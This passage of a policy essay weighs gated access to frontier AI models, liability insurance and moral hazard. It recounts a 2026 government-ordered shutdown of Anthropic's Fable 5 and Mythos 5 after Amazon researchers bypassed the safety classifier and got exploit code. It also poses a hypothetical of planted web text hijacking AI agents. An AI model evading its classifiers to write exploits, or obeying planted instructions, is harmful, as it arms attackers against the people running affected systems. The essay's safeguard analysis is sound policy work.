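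The developer's care matters most. Its check pays for itself if the developer bears more than a fifteenth of the harm, so an insurer could cover 90% of each loss and the developer would still save money by keeping the check. The $30 million check prevents 0.9 attacks on average, so a deductible would have to exceed about $33 million per attack to give the developer the same incentive. A small developer might be unable to pay that much, and then the insurer would have to rely on inspections.

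Liability insurance often lacks safeguards against carelessness, such as making policyholders pay part of each claim. *Liability and Liability Insurance for Medical Malpractice* (Danzon, 1985) noted that doctors typically had almost complete cover, although standard theory predicts that they should share the cost. Danzon's explanation is that even careful doctors want cover because courts sometimes judge negligence wrongly. Insurers also have less reason to fight a claim if the doctor pays part of it. An AI developer would probably want complete cover too if courts might judge negligence wrongly in its case.

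### Evidence from cars and fuel tanks

Most American states made car insurance compulsory after 1970. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used these laws to study how insurance affects driving in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Places with many uninsured drivers differ in other ways from places with few, so they looked at changes in insurance that the laws caused. The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Cohen and Dehejia estimate that each percentage-point drop in uninsured drivers raised traffic deaths by about 2%.

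If that is right, a typical law should have raised deaths by nearly 5%. But the laws had no clear overall effect on deaths, and the sign of the estimate changed with the sample and the controls. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law. This is plausible, but anyone deciding whether to make insurance compulsory should care more about the overall effect, which is unclear, than about the 2%. The 2% also applies only to drivers whom the laws pushed into buying insurance, who may have been riskier than most.

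Two other results are consistent with this. *On the Road Again* found that American states that raised the minimum cover drivers must buy had higher death rates between 1982 and 2006. Cohen and Dehejia also estimated that laws limiting drivers' right to sue each other raised deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year. Some earlier studies of those laws had found more deaths, others fewer, and others no significant effect.

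The laws that limited lawsuits are called "no-fault" laws, but the no-fault liability that Trout wants for AI developers is nearly the opposite. The car laws reduced what a careless driver could owe, while Trout's rule would increase what a developer could owe. If limiting drivers' liability did lead to more road deaths, that supports making developers liable.

Drivers behave differently when their insurer monitors their driving. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studies an American insurer that invited new customers to plug a tracking device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded things such as speeding, hard braking and driving at night, and drivers with good scores later paid lower premiums. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

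Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers' claims during and after monitoring, and used drivers who were never monitored to control for general trends. Drivers made 23% fewer claims in the period when they had the device, or about 30% fewer if they had been monitored for the whole six months. This change in behaviour accounts for 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers. The rest seems to reflect safer drivers choosing to be monitored.

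The insurer also learned more from the scores than it could have from claims. After monitoring ended, the best-scoring fifth of drivers were about 60% safer than unmonitored drivers, and the worst-scoring fifth about 40% riskier. This is encouraging for insurers of AI deployers, because deployers would make claims even more rarely than drivers do. But only 10% to 20% of drivers completed the programme, and the average driver would have paid an estimated $93 to avoid being monitored. Those who volunteered may also have found it easier than other drivers to change how they drove. Deployers with something to hide would presumably refuse inspection, so an insurer would have to make it compulsory.

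The best evidence on premiums comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, the United States began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged every owner the same, whatever the condition of their tanks. By the mid-1990s, the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois rescued its fund with a higher petrol tax, but Michigan closed its fund and owners had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer equipment.

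Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in Michigan with leaks in neighbouring states that kept their funds. Michigan's share of tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to its neighbours, which prevented over 3,000 leaks in eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. Owners had replaced or closed old tanks before they leaked. Unreported leaks are unlikely to explain the drop, since owners risked a fine of $11,000 a day for failing to report one.

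The study compares two kinds of insurance, so it shows that risk-based premiums work better than flat ones, but not whether insured owners were more careful than they would have been without insurance. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) address that question in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* They argue that insurance can achieve an efficient level of care where fines fail, because small firms escape fines through bankruptcy.

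An insurer can check a tank's age and material. It could also check whether a developer asks for client references or still accepts API keys, so premiums for developers could resemble Michigan's for tanks. Pricing the risk of a developer's individual users would be much harder, because the danger an attacker poses depends on their intent, which an insurer can't easily see.

Moral hazard also varies with the size of the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews studies in which insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes led to more of it, while insurance against catastrophic leaks led to fewer leaks. In one laboratory experiment, people were less prone to moral hazard when losses were very unlikely. These findings favour insurance for AI catastrophes, which would be rare and large, but the laboratory result may not apply to AI developers, who differ greatly from people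 in an experiment.

### When the loss is a crime

Insurance against crime can change what criminals do, as well as how careful the victim is. Suppose an uninsured company would pay a $1 million ransom one time in four, so an extortionist can expect $250,000 from attacking it. If insurance makes the company twice as likely to pay, the extortionist can expect $500,000 and has more reason to attack. But if the insurer also bargains the ransom down to $400,000, the extortionist can expect only $200,000, which is less than if the company had no insurance.

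Kidnap insurers at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, all try to keep ransoms low, because a large payment by one insurer would encourage kidnappers to demand more from the other insurers' customers. The economist Anja Shortland described their methods in a 2017 study. Specialist negotiators bargain slowly to convince the kidnappers that there is no more money. Insurers repay the ransom afterwards instead of supplying the cash, and they expect customers to keep their cover secret.

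Insurers can more easily make policyholders careful when only a few insurers sell the cover. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that scholars consider the concentration of the kidnap insurance market critical to its success. It also cites anecdotal evidence that banning kidnap insurance may have reduced kidnappings. Both could be true, since disciplined insurance may be better than undisciplined insurance but worse than none.

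Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, is a harder case. A hospital with locked records can't bargain for weeks, and many more companies sell cyber insurance than kidnap insurance. The legal scholars Kyle Logue and Adam Shniderman argued in 2021 for banning most insurance that repays ransoms, while requiring insurers to cover the other costs of an attack.

It is hard to tell whether cyber insurance has encouraged ransomware. After an unexpected surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. The timing is consistent with insurance attracting attackers, but equally consistent with criminals finding a profitable new method and insured victims reporting it, since uninsured victims had little reason to tell anyone. The insurers' surprise does suggest that they had not foreseen how criminals would respond.

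The effect of insurance on misuse of AI depends on who holds the policy. A hospital's own ransom cover could make it a better target, while a developer's liability policy wouldn't, because it pays the hospital and not the attacker. But a hospital that expected the developer's insurer to compensate it might spend less on backups, and a fraudster could stage an attack on their own company and claim for the damage.

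Insurers that make their customers safer may also push criminals towards other victims. If an extortionist gives up on an insured hospital and attacks an uninsured one instead, the insurer saves money but the public is no safer. Refusing the extortionist access to the AI model protects both hospitals, provided that they can't use another model for the attack.

### What cyber insurance taught the sceptics

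The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the general case against relying on insurers in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). They gathered examples of insurers that failed to counter moral hazard, underpriced risks to win business, or helped customers avoid blame by box-ticking and hiding information. They also argue that a deductible shouldn't count as insurance making people careful, because it is the part of the loss that the customer hasn't insured. Trout concedes that they have a point, but replies that even a small deductible can greatly affect behaviour.

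In studies that Trout cites, company directors' insurers also often did little to prevent misconduct, and employers' insurers mostly coached their customers in how to avoid discrimination lawsuits, with less attention to improving the workplace.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, apply the argument to AI using the history of cyber insurance. Insurers lacked data at first because American states required companies to report breaches of personal data but not most other attacks, so early policies covered little except data breaches. When insurers built up their own records, attackers changed tactics, which made the records less useful.

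Insurers also struggled to judge how risky their customers were. They relied on long questionnaires, which could show that a company used multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) but often not whether it had set it up properly. Brokers and customers pressed for lighter checks, and an insurer that insisted on thorough ones risked losing business to a rival. Most premiums came to depend on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security might pay the same as before, as with the flat premiums that did little to make fuel tanks safer.

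Insurers often failed to learn which safeguards worked even after an attack, partly because the lawyers they supplied sometimes didn't want anyone to record what protection the attacked company had. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave similarly, helping developers limit their liability without making AI systems much safer.

The argument is especially strong for misuse. If an attacker uses a model to find a flaw and write the malware, the victim and its insurer may never learn that the model was involved. The developer's insurer would then receive claims for little of the harm that the developer's carelessness caused, and would have little reason to demand stricter access controls. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that require companies to report incidents and safeguards, which would give insurers and governments information they could use.

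Other evidence is more favorable to cyber insurers. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, an article in Tech Policy Press, credits insurers' nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. Wolff wrote in Tufts Now in 2026 that insurers' advice on security had improved as data accumulated. But she expects AI to be harder to insure than cyber risk, because it is more complex and changes faster.

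### When prevention is cheaper than lawyers

Trout accepts much of this history but blames the law for part of it, since a liability insurer will pay for lawyers instead of prevention whenever lawyers are cheaper. Suppose an insurer covers all of the liability of the developer in the pool, and can pay for the $30 million check, $10 million of legal work, or both. The table compares two legal systems. In one, lawyers can defeat 95% of claims, perhaps because victims can rarely prove negligence. In the other, liability is strict and clear, and lawyers can defeat only 10%.

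| Insurer pays for | Insurer's cost if lawyers defeat 95% of claims | Insurer's cost if lawyers defeat 10% | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Lawyers | $35 million | $460 million | $500 million |
| Check | $80 million | $80 million | $50 million |
| Both | $42.5 million | $85 million | $50 million |

Under the first system, the insurer does best to hire lawyers and skip the check, so attackers cause ten times as much harm as they would with the check. Under the second, it pays only for the check. The check costs so little compared with the harm that the insurer skips it only if its lawyers can defeat more than fourteen in fifteen claims. That success rate would be remarkable for car accidents, but may be realistic for attacks whose victims don't know which model was involved.

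This also limits Trout's remedy. No-fault liability spares victims from proving that the developer was careless, but they must still prove that its model helped the attacker. Rules on keeping logs and reporting incidents would probably help them more. Trout supports such rules, and says that laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches led cyber insurers to focus on reducing harm because hiding it had become harder.

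His main precedent for clear liability is workers' compensation. American employers became clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working practices also changed in those decades, so insurers can't be credited with the whole decline, though they promoted some of the changes.

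Trout's other remedy is specialised insurers. Abraham and Schwarcz, though sceptical, accept that insurers with a narrow focus can be quite effective at reducing losses. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. But it already insured the industry before the Three Mile Island accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* grants that sceptics have a point here and treats it as another reason to prefer mutuals.

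Strict liability could also cost more than it saves. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health or other insurance. If the developer's insurer also covers their injuries, customers pay for both policies through higher prices. For everyday injuries, that cost could exceed the benefit of greater safety. The objection is weaker for a disaster that bankrupts the victims' insurers, or for losses that ordinary policies exclude.

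### Complacency behind a gate

Screening users may create moral hazard too, because a provider that trusts its screening may watch approved users less closely. Providers also deliberately loosen their safety classifiers for approved users, since that is why people apply.

How much this matters depends on the quality of the check. If a check stops a share g of attackers, and the rest become k times as likely to succeed because they face fewer safeguards, then the expected harm is

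(1 − g) × k

times what it would have been if everyone had kept the ordinary safeguards. A check that stops 90% of attackers does more harm than good only if k is greater than ten. A check that stops half of them fails as soon as k passes two. A mediocre check was worthwhile earlier, when every attacker had the same 5% chance of success, but it may be worse than useless if it unlocks a much more permissive model.

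There is little direct evidence on whether this happens. No AI provider appears to have published figures that compare misuse rates for approved and ordinary accounts. The unauthorised group that gained access to Mythos Preview reportedly kept it for two weeks, which suggests that nobody was watching that route closely, but one breach can't establish a pattern. Some approved users may be watched more than ordinary ones, since OpenAI requires its biology customers to report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

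The monitored drivers made fewer claims while the device was in the car and more after it was removed, even though the insurer had by then identified them as a safer group than average. An approved security firm might also become less careful once its application has succeeded, though the evidence from drivers is indirect. A provider could test how quickly its monitors notice misuse by having its own staff misuse a few approved accounts.

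## What happens to gates in a crisis

A provider that learns its safeguards have failed can switch a model off. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. The order covered only some of the models' users, but everyone lost access.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Anthropic expected people to try to get around Fable's safeguards, and had doubled the number of staff working on them in the month before launch.

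Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found one. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, according to Fortune (2026).

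Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

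Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington to work on a fix. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the National Security Agency found the first changes inadequate, according to a US official cited in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

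Fable came back with a stricter classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The extra strictness outlasted the ban, though Anthropic later loosened its limits with Fable 5.1.

OpenAI was also dealing with the same officials. The government asked for a limited start after OpenAI showed it GPT-5.6 Sol, though nobody had reported a serious bypass of the model's safeguards. On 26 June OpenAI released Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the Trump administration, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Sol reached the general public on 9 July, after the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

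### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public defence of the order. *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) summarises his account. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails that separate Fable from Mythos's cyber abilities. According to him, officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government "reluctantly" issued the order.

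Axios's *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* reports that another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos also contributed, according to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access when they discussed the bypass. Still, an unauthorised group had used Mythos Preview in April, so officials had some reason to doubt Anthropic's controls.

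Anthropic acknowledged the bypass but denied that it mattered. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* warned that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every bypass.

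Many security experts agreed. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatures by the Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 two days later. The letter argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 could do what had alarmed the White House. Stamos later told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thought the government's response was far out of proportion to Amazon's report. Anthropic had shown her the report, so she was not a wholly independent judge, but Stamos reached the same view.

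The critics seem to be right that this bypass added little danger. The government's best argument is that on 12 June officials had a report that someone had got past part of the barrier around a model with unusual hacking abilities, and they could not tell within a few hours how much further the method would go. That could justify a short closure, but it doesn't explain why officials left alone the other models that could do the same thing. An official told Axios that those models did not reach the bar Mythos had set. That makes sense only if the bypass might have led to Mythos's stronger abilities, and Anthropic found that it did not.

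### A category nobody had recorded

The order depended on users' nationality, which people don't have to give when they open an account. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that providers ask for details such as an email address, and that people can easily fake their location with a virtual private network. Knowing every user's location still would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States.

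This is more surprising for Mythos 5, whose users Anthropic had chosen, than for Fable, which was open to the public. But Mythos's gate admitted organisations, so Anthropic could approve an American bank without knowing which of its analysts held foreign passports.

The government solved this in its letter of 26 June by granting exemptions by organisation. The letter exempted a list of organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic could carry out that rule because it knew which organisations its customers were. Mythos, the more dangerous model, also came back first because it had a list of users, while Fable had to wait until officials were content to let everyone back in.

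Customers can have the same problem with their own users. A firm may have built Fable into a sales tool or coding assistant that its staff use without logging in to Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems called the models and which foreign employees could reach them through those systems. Anthropic could not have done this for them, because it sees a firm's requests but not who made them.

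### The government takes over the switch

Before June, Anthropic and OpenAI decided who got access. By 26 June they were giving access to customers the government had approved. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to change Anthropic's list "at any time", so a power company could have passed all of Anthropic's checks and still lost access to the model overnight.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that let federal agencies examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order ruled out compulsory licences. Ten days later one person familiar with the dispute described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime".

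The government used export law, which normally restricts sales of things like advanced chips. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a company by letter, without public consultation, which suits an emergency. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and thought the legal authority plausible. It is less clear whether using a model on an American server counts as an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought it didn't already apply.

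Officials may have good reasons to overrule a provider. They may have intelligence that the company lacks, such as evidence of foreign spying, and they answer to voters for the safety of power grids and banks. But the letter of 12 June gave no details of the concern, so Anthropic couldn't tell what it had to fix. The letter also relied on one company's private report about another company's product. Amazon had little obvious reason to damage a firm it had invested in, but a competitor might make such a report in bad faith to get the same result.

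Both developers accepted the restrictions but objected to the process. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users who need them, including cyber defenders. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with transparent and fair procedures. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, complained that appointees were "deciding who's in and who's out" without any law or oversight. A published rule would answer much of this criticism, but the power to control access would still pass from the companies to officials.

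### Defenders lose a tool

Closing a gate cuts off only the people who were getting access through it. Edgard Capdevielle, head of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that "while defenders are bound by policy, attackers are not", and that companies must assume that attackers already have frontier models or something nearly as good. Stamos thought that Chinese open models were not far behind Fable 5 at analysing security flaws.

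The critics' two main claims are in tension, though. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi could do everything that alarmed the White House, defenders could use them for the same work and would have lost little. Anthropic's other models also stayed available. The clearest loss was Mythos 5, which was much better at serious security work. Vetted defenders went without it for two weeks, and partners outside the United States waited longer because the list of 26 June covered only American organisations. Nobody appears to have counted the flaws that stayed unfixed as a result.

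Stamos and Moussouris worried more about later models. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), developers may remove a model's ability to find flaws if they fear punishment for releasing it. Moussouris said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The stricter classifier that came with Fable's return is a small example.

### Urgent demand and slow checks

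The opposite problem arises when a provider has to give many people access at once. A hospital whose network is under attack needs help within hours, so even the two days Anthropic aims for in its lowest cyber tier could be too long.

Checks that rely on human reviewers also recover slowly from a surge in applications. Suppose a provider can review 500 applications a day and normally receives 400, but in an emergency receives 3,000 a day for a week. By the end of that week, 17,500 are waiting, and the last person in the queue will wait five weeks for an answer. When demand returns to normal, the provider has only 100 reviews a day to spare, so it needs about six months to clear the backlog.

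In a crisis, a provider could shorten the queue by checking applicants less. If that lowered the share of attackers it caught from 90% to 50%, the expected harm from those who got through would be five times as high. Attackers could also read about the emergency and apply while the checks were weaker.

The autumn of 2026 might have tested this. AI-assisted attacks were already rising in October when news leaked of two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, before its maintainers had released the fixes. *The cyberpocalypse is here — sort of* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that government websites, the Internet Archive and other services went offline while their operators patched them.

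Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published figures on applications or waiting times for those weeks, so it is unclear whether vetting kept up. The delays in Anthropic's middle-tier reviews are consistent with vetting having fallen behind, but the company hasn't connected them to the attacks.

The PHP emergency may not have needed much new vetting, because the defenders who most needed the model already had it. The security firm Calif found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI then spent two months preparing protections with PHP's maintainers, the security companies Wiz and Cloudflare, and others. The thousands of people running websites needed the patch, which anyone could install. The wider rise in attacks was similar, because defenders can usually fix familiar weaknesses without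 a frontier model.

Hashim and colleagues judge that the episode went about as well as it could have, apart from the leak. That is good evidence for giving selected defenders early access, but we can infer little from it about a crisis in which thousands of organisations need a restricted model in the same week, for example because attackers have found many new flaws at once and nobody has written patches yet.

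### What a short closure is worth

Defenders of gates can reply that June would have gone worse if Anthropic had published the models' files, because no order could have recalled them. Instead, Anthropic took both models offline within five hours of receiving the letter. It restored one to important users in two weeks and the other to everyone in less than three.

The pool can be used to estimate when a closure is worthwhile. After the 90% check, about 98,000 honest users and two attackers remain, with $50 million of expected harm, treated here as an annual figure. If access is worth $2,000 a year to the average honest user, switching it off for a day costs honest users about $540,000 in total and, on an ordinary day, prevents about $140,000 of expected harm.

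Now suppose somebody reports a bypass that has a 95% chance of adding no danger and a 5% chance of multiplying the expected harm by a hundred. Closing for a day prevents about $815,000 of harm on average, so the provider should close while it investigates. If tests on the first day show that the bypass is minor, there is no longer a case for staying closed, because eighteen more days would cost honest users about $7 million more than the harm prevented.

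With these invented numbers, the government was right to want a pause on 12 June but should have ended it before July. The real case is less clear. Officials needed time to run their own tests because they couldn't rely on the word of a company that wanted its product back. But Fable had hundreds of millions of users, by Anthropic's account, so each day of closure was a large loss. And if attackers could switch to another model, the closure prevented less harm than calculated.

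Shutting off access also can't undo what the model has already done. A user who obtained working attack code on 10 June still had it on 13 June. And a shutoff works only when the provider knows about the problem, as the Mythos Preview breach showed.

Frequent closures would have another drawback. The R Street Institute argues that foreign customers will see dependence on American models as a liability and look for other suppliers. Some of those suppliers might have no gate.

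### Closing part of the gate

Much of the harm in June came from cutting off every user. A provider that had stored more information about its users could have cut off fewer of them. Suppose that 60% of the 98,000 users are American and that 90% of those have already proved it. An order like the one on 12 June would then leave about 53,000 people with access instead of none.

Collecting passports from hundreds of millions of chatbot users, in case a government one day asks about nationality, would be an excessive intrusion on their privacy. It is more reasonable for a few thousand vetted security workers, many of whom already show photo ID, although a driving licence usually doesn't record nationality. Their employers could hold the details and confirm only whether an order covers each user. The R Street Institute notes that nationality checks wouldn't stop an American from passing the model's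 answers to someone abroad. In the next emergency, a government might also ask about something else nobody had recorded, such as who owns the customer.

Closing access by type of work avoids some of this. OpenAI says it is working with its business customers to develop access "calibrated to the risk of a customer, user, or workload." With controls like these, a provider could block exploit writing for a week while still letting everyone use the model to review code.

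A partial closure needs some agreement on how bad a bypass is, and in June there was none. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners have since started drafting a common scale. Anthropic's proposal in *Redeploying Fable 5* scores a bypass on four things:

- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
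- how easily other people can find it

The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same. Adding the scores would give half marks to a trick that everybody knew and that worked on the first try, even if it unlocked nothing new. Multiplying them would avoid this.

Anthropic promises to start countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the worst kind, such as one that criminals are already using to do devastating damage to banks or power grids. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. The proposal doesn't specify how much access to remove at each level of severity, but Anthropic distinguishes three sorts of bypass, and a rule could attach a response to each. The last column here is only an illustration.

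| Bypass | What it unlocks | What might close |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Work that the classifier blocks only as a precaution | Nothing, while the provider updates the classifier |
| Narrow but harmful | One kind of dangerous work | That kind of work, for users who have not passed a check |
| Universal | A whole class of dangerous work | The model for the general public, while listed defenders keep it |

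On this scale, Anthropic would have classed the Amazon bypass as minor and nobody would have lost access. But the government would be unlikely to let the company do the scoring. Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition, and a scale drafted by developers can't bind officials who take that view. It would help if the testing centre at the Commerce Department scored each report within a deadline and published the result.

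The last row depends on having a list of defenders before the emergency starts. Officials and Anthropic agreed the June list two weeks into the shutdown. If a list had been ready on 12 June, those hundred or so organisations might not have lost Mythos 5. In a May letter released by Rep. Latta's office (2026), members of Congress had already asked the national cyber director to expand controlled access for trusted defenders. OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI, which lets a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, is a partial precedent (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

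An emergency list would favour large organisations, as the top tiers of the ordinary programmes do, and it would have to leave room for victims nobody had anticipated. A national cyber agency could vouch for a small hospital within an hour, and the provider could give the hospital access that expires after a week. The provider would also have to guard listed accounts more closely than usual, because they would be the only ones still working during a closure and thieves would pay more for them.

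## What happens to prices and insurance in a crisis

The June order cut off users' access to Fable 5 within five hours. Insurance responds much more slowly, because an insurer usually fixes a premium for a year. After a large enough loss, the insurer may not offer to renew the policy at any price. A plan that relies on insurers to price dangerous capabilities therefore has to work in the years just after a disaster, when coverage may be unavailable.

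### Why cover shrinks when people want it

An insurer can promise only as much as its capital could plausibly pay. Suppose an insurer has $1 billion of capital and keeps $1 for every $10 of cover it sells, so it can sell $10 billion. It expects annual claims of 1% of that cover. Its investors want a 10% annual return on the capital, which adds another 1%. A customer who buys $10 million of cover therefore pays $200,000 a year.

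A disaster then costs the insurer $400 million more than it collected. On the old terms, the remaining $600 million would support $6 billion of cover. But the insurer now doubts its own estimates, so it keeps $1 for every $7.50 of cover and can sell only $4.5 billion. It also expects claims to cost 2% of cover, and investors, who have the same doubts, want a 15% return, which adds another 2%. The $10 million policy now costs $400,000, and the insurer has less than half as much cover to sell as before, while other companies that have read the news want more.

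The economists Anne Gron and Ralph Winter each published an explanation of this kind in 1994. In both, insurers find it expensive to raise money from outside investors after a loss, so they rebuild their capital from profits, which takes time and requires high premiums.

Kenneth Froot and Paul O'Connell later studied 25 years of catastrophe reinsurance contracts, which insurers buy to cover their own losses, in the United States to see whether lost capital or revised estimates mattered more. The period included Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in 1992. They concluded that a shortage of capital explained most of the change in prices after a loss.

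If the same holds for AI, premiums will be least useful as an incentive just after a disaster, because insurers that have run short of money will raise them for careful and careless developers alike.

### How one flaw could reach thousands of companies

AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but could not price an error in a widely used AI model that produced thousands of claims at once.

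Suppose somebody finds a piece of text that hijacks any AI agent running on a popular model, and plants it on web pages that those agents read. Ten thousand insured companies each lose $1 million in the same fortnight, for a total of $10 billion. That is more than the roughly $9.46 billion that insurers collected in American cyber premiums in all of 2025, according to *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026).

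Misuse could also cause a similar loss. If criminals learn how to get past a model's safeguards, hundreds of them might gain the same ability in the same week. Their victims need not use the model, so an insurer could not limit its exposure by asking customers which AI they use.

Hurricanes also strike many policyholders at once, and reinsurers cover them. But Leung and colleagues argue that a failed model is harder to insure because it has no outside trigger, such as a named storm, and no obvious scale of severity. The possible loss also grows as more companies adopt the model, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. A regulator can also cause such a failure by withdrawing a model, as happened in June, which affects every company that depends on it.

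Restricting access to the strongest models can make this risk harder to price. CSIS cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot evaluate these models while access is restricted, and so must "price uncertainty rather than risk". A developer could partly fix this by giving insurers' testers access.

Dependence on a shared provider does not always cause ruinous losses. From 12 to 14 November 2026, a fault during a network upgrade disrupted Microsoft 365 for about 38 hours, 18 of them severe. *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M* (Howard, 2026) collected estimates of the insured loss. The analytics firm CyberCube thought it would most likely be under $100 million, partly because customers found workarounds and many policies don't cover a supplier's accidental failure. Even an estimate of $1 billion would be well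 below the level at which cyber catastrophe bonds pay out (Willard, 2026, *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*). Attackers who exploit a shared flaw could do more lasting harm, because they can steal or destroy things that nobody can restore, whereas an outage mostly ends when the service returns.

### What happened after three shocks

Before September 2001, American insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost. The attacks of 11 September caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers owed $32.5 billion, more than for any previous event. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how insurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and also raised prices and cut cover for unrelated risks. O'Hare airport in Chicago had paid about $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover.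 After the attacks, it was offered $150 million of cover for $6.9 million, about 275 times as much per dollar of cover.

Airlines had even less time to adjust. Within days of the attacks, their insurers gave seven days' notice that they would cut cover for harm to people on the ground from war and terrorism. Governments had to provide that cover to keep planes flying.

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, requiring insurers to offer terrorism cover and promising that the government would share very large losses. Under the 2019 renewal, an insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its yearly premiums in the covered lines of business. The government then pays 80% of the rest, and the programme as a whole is capped at $100 billion. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection.

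NotPetya caused American cyber insurers little trouble, but their losses rose sharply during the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021. The broker Marsh found that American cyber insurance prices in the last quarter of 2021 were 130% higher than a year earlier, and many insurers cut the cover they would sell to one customer.

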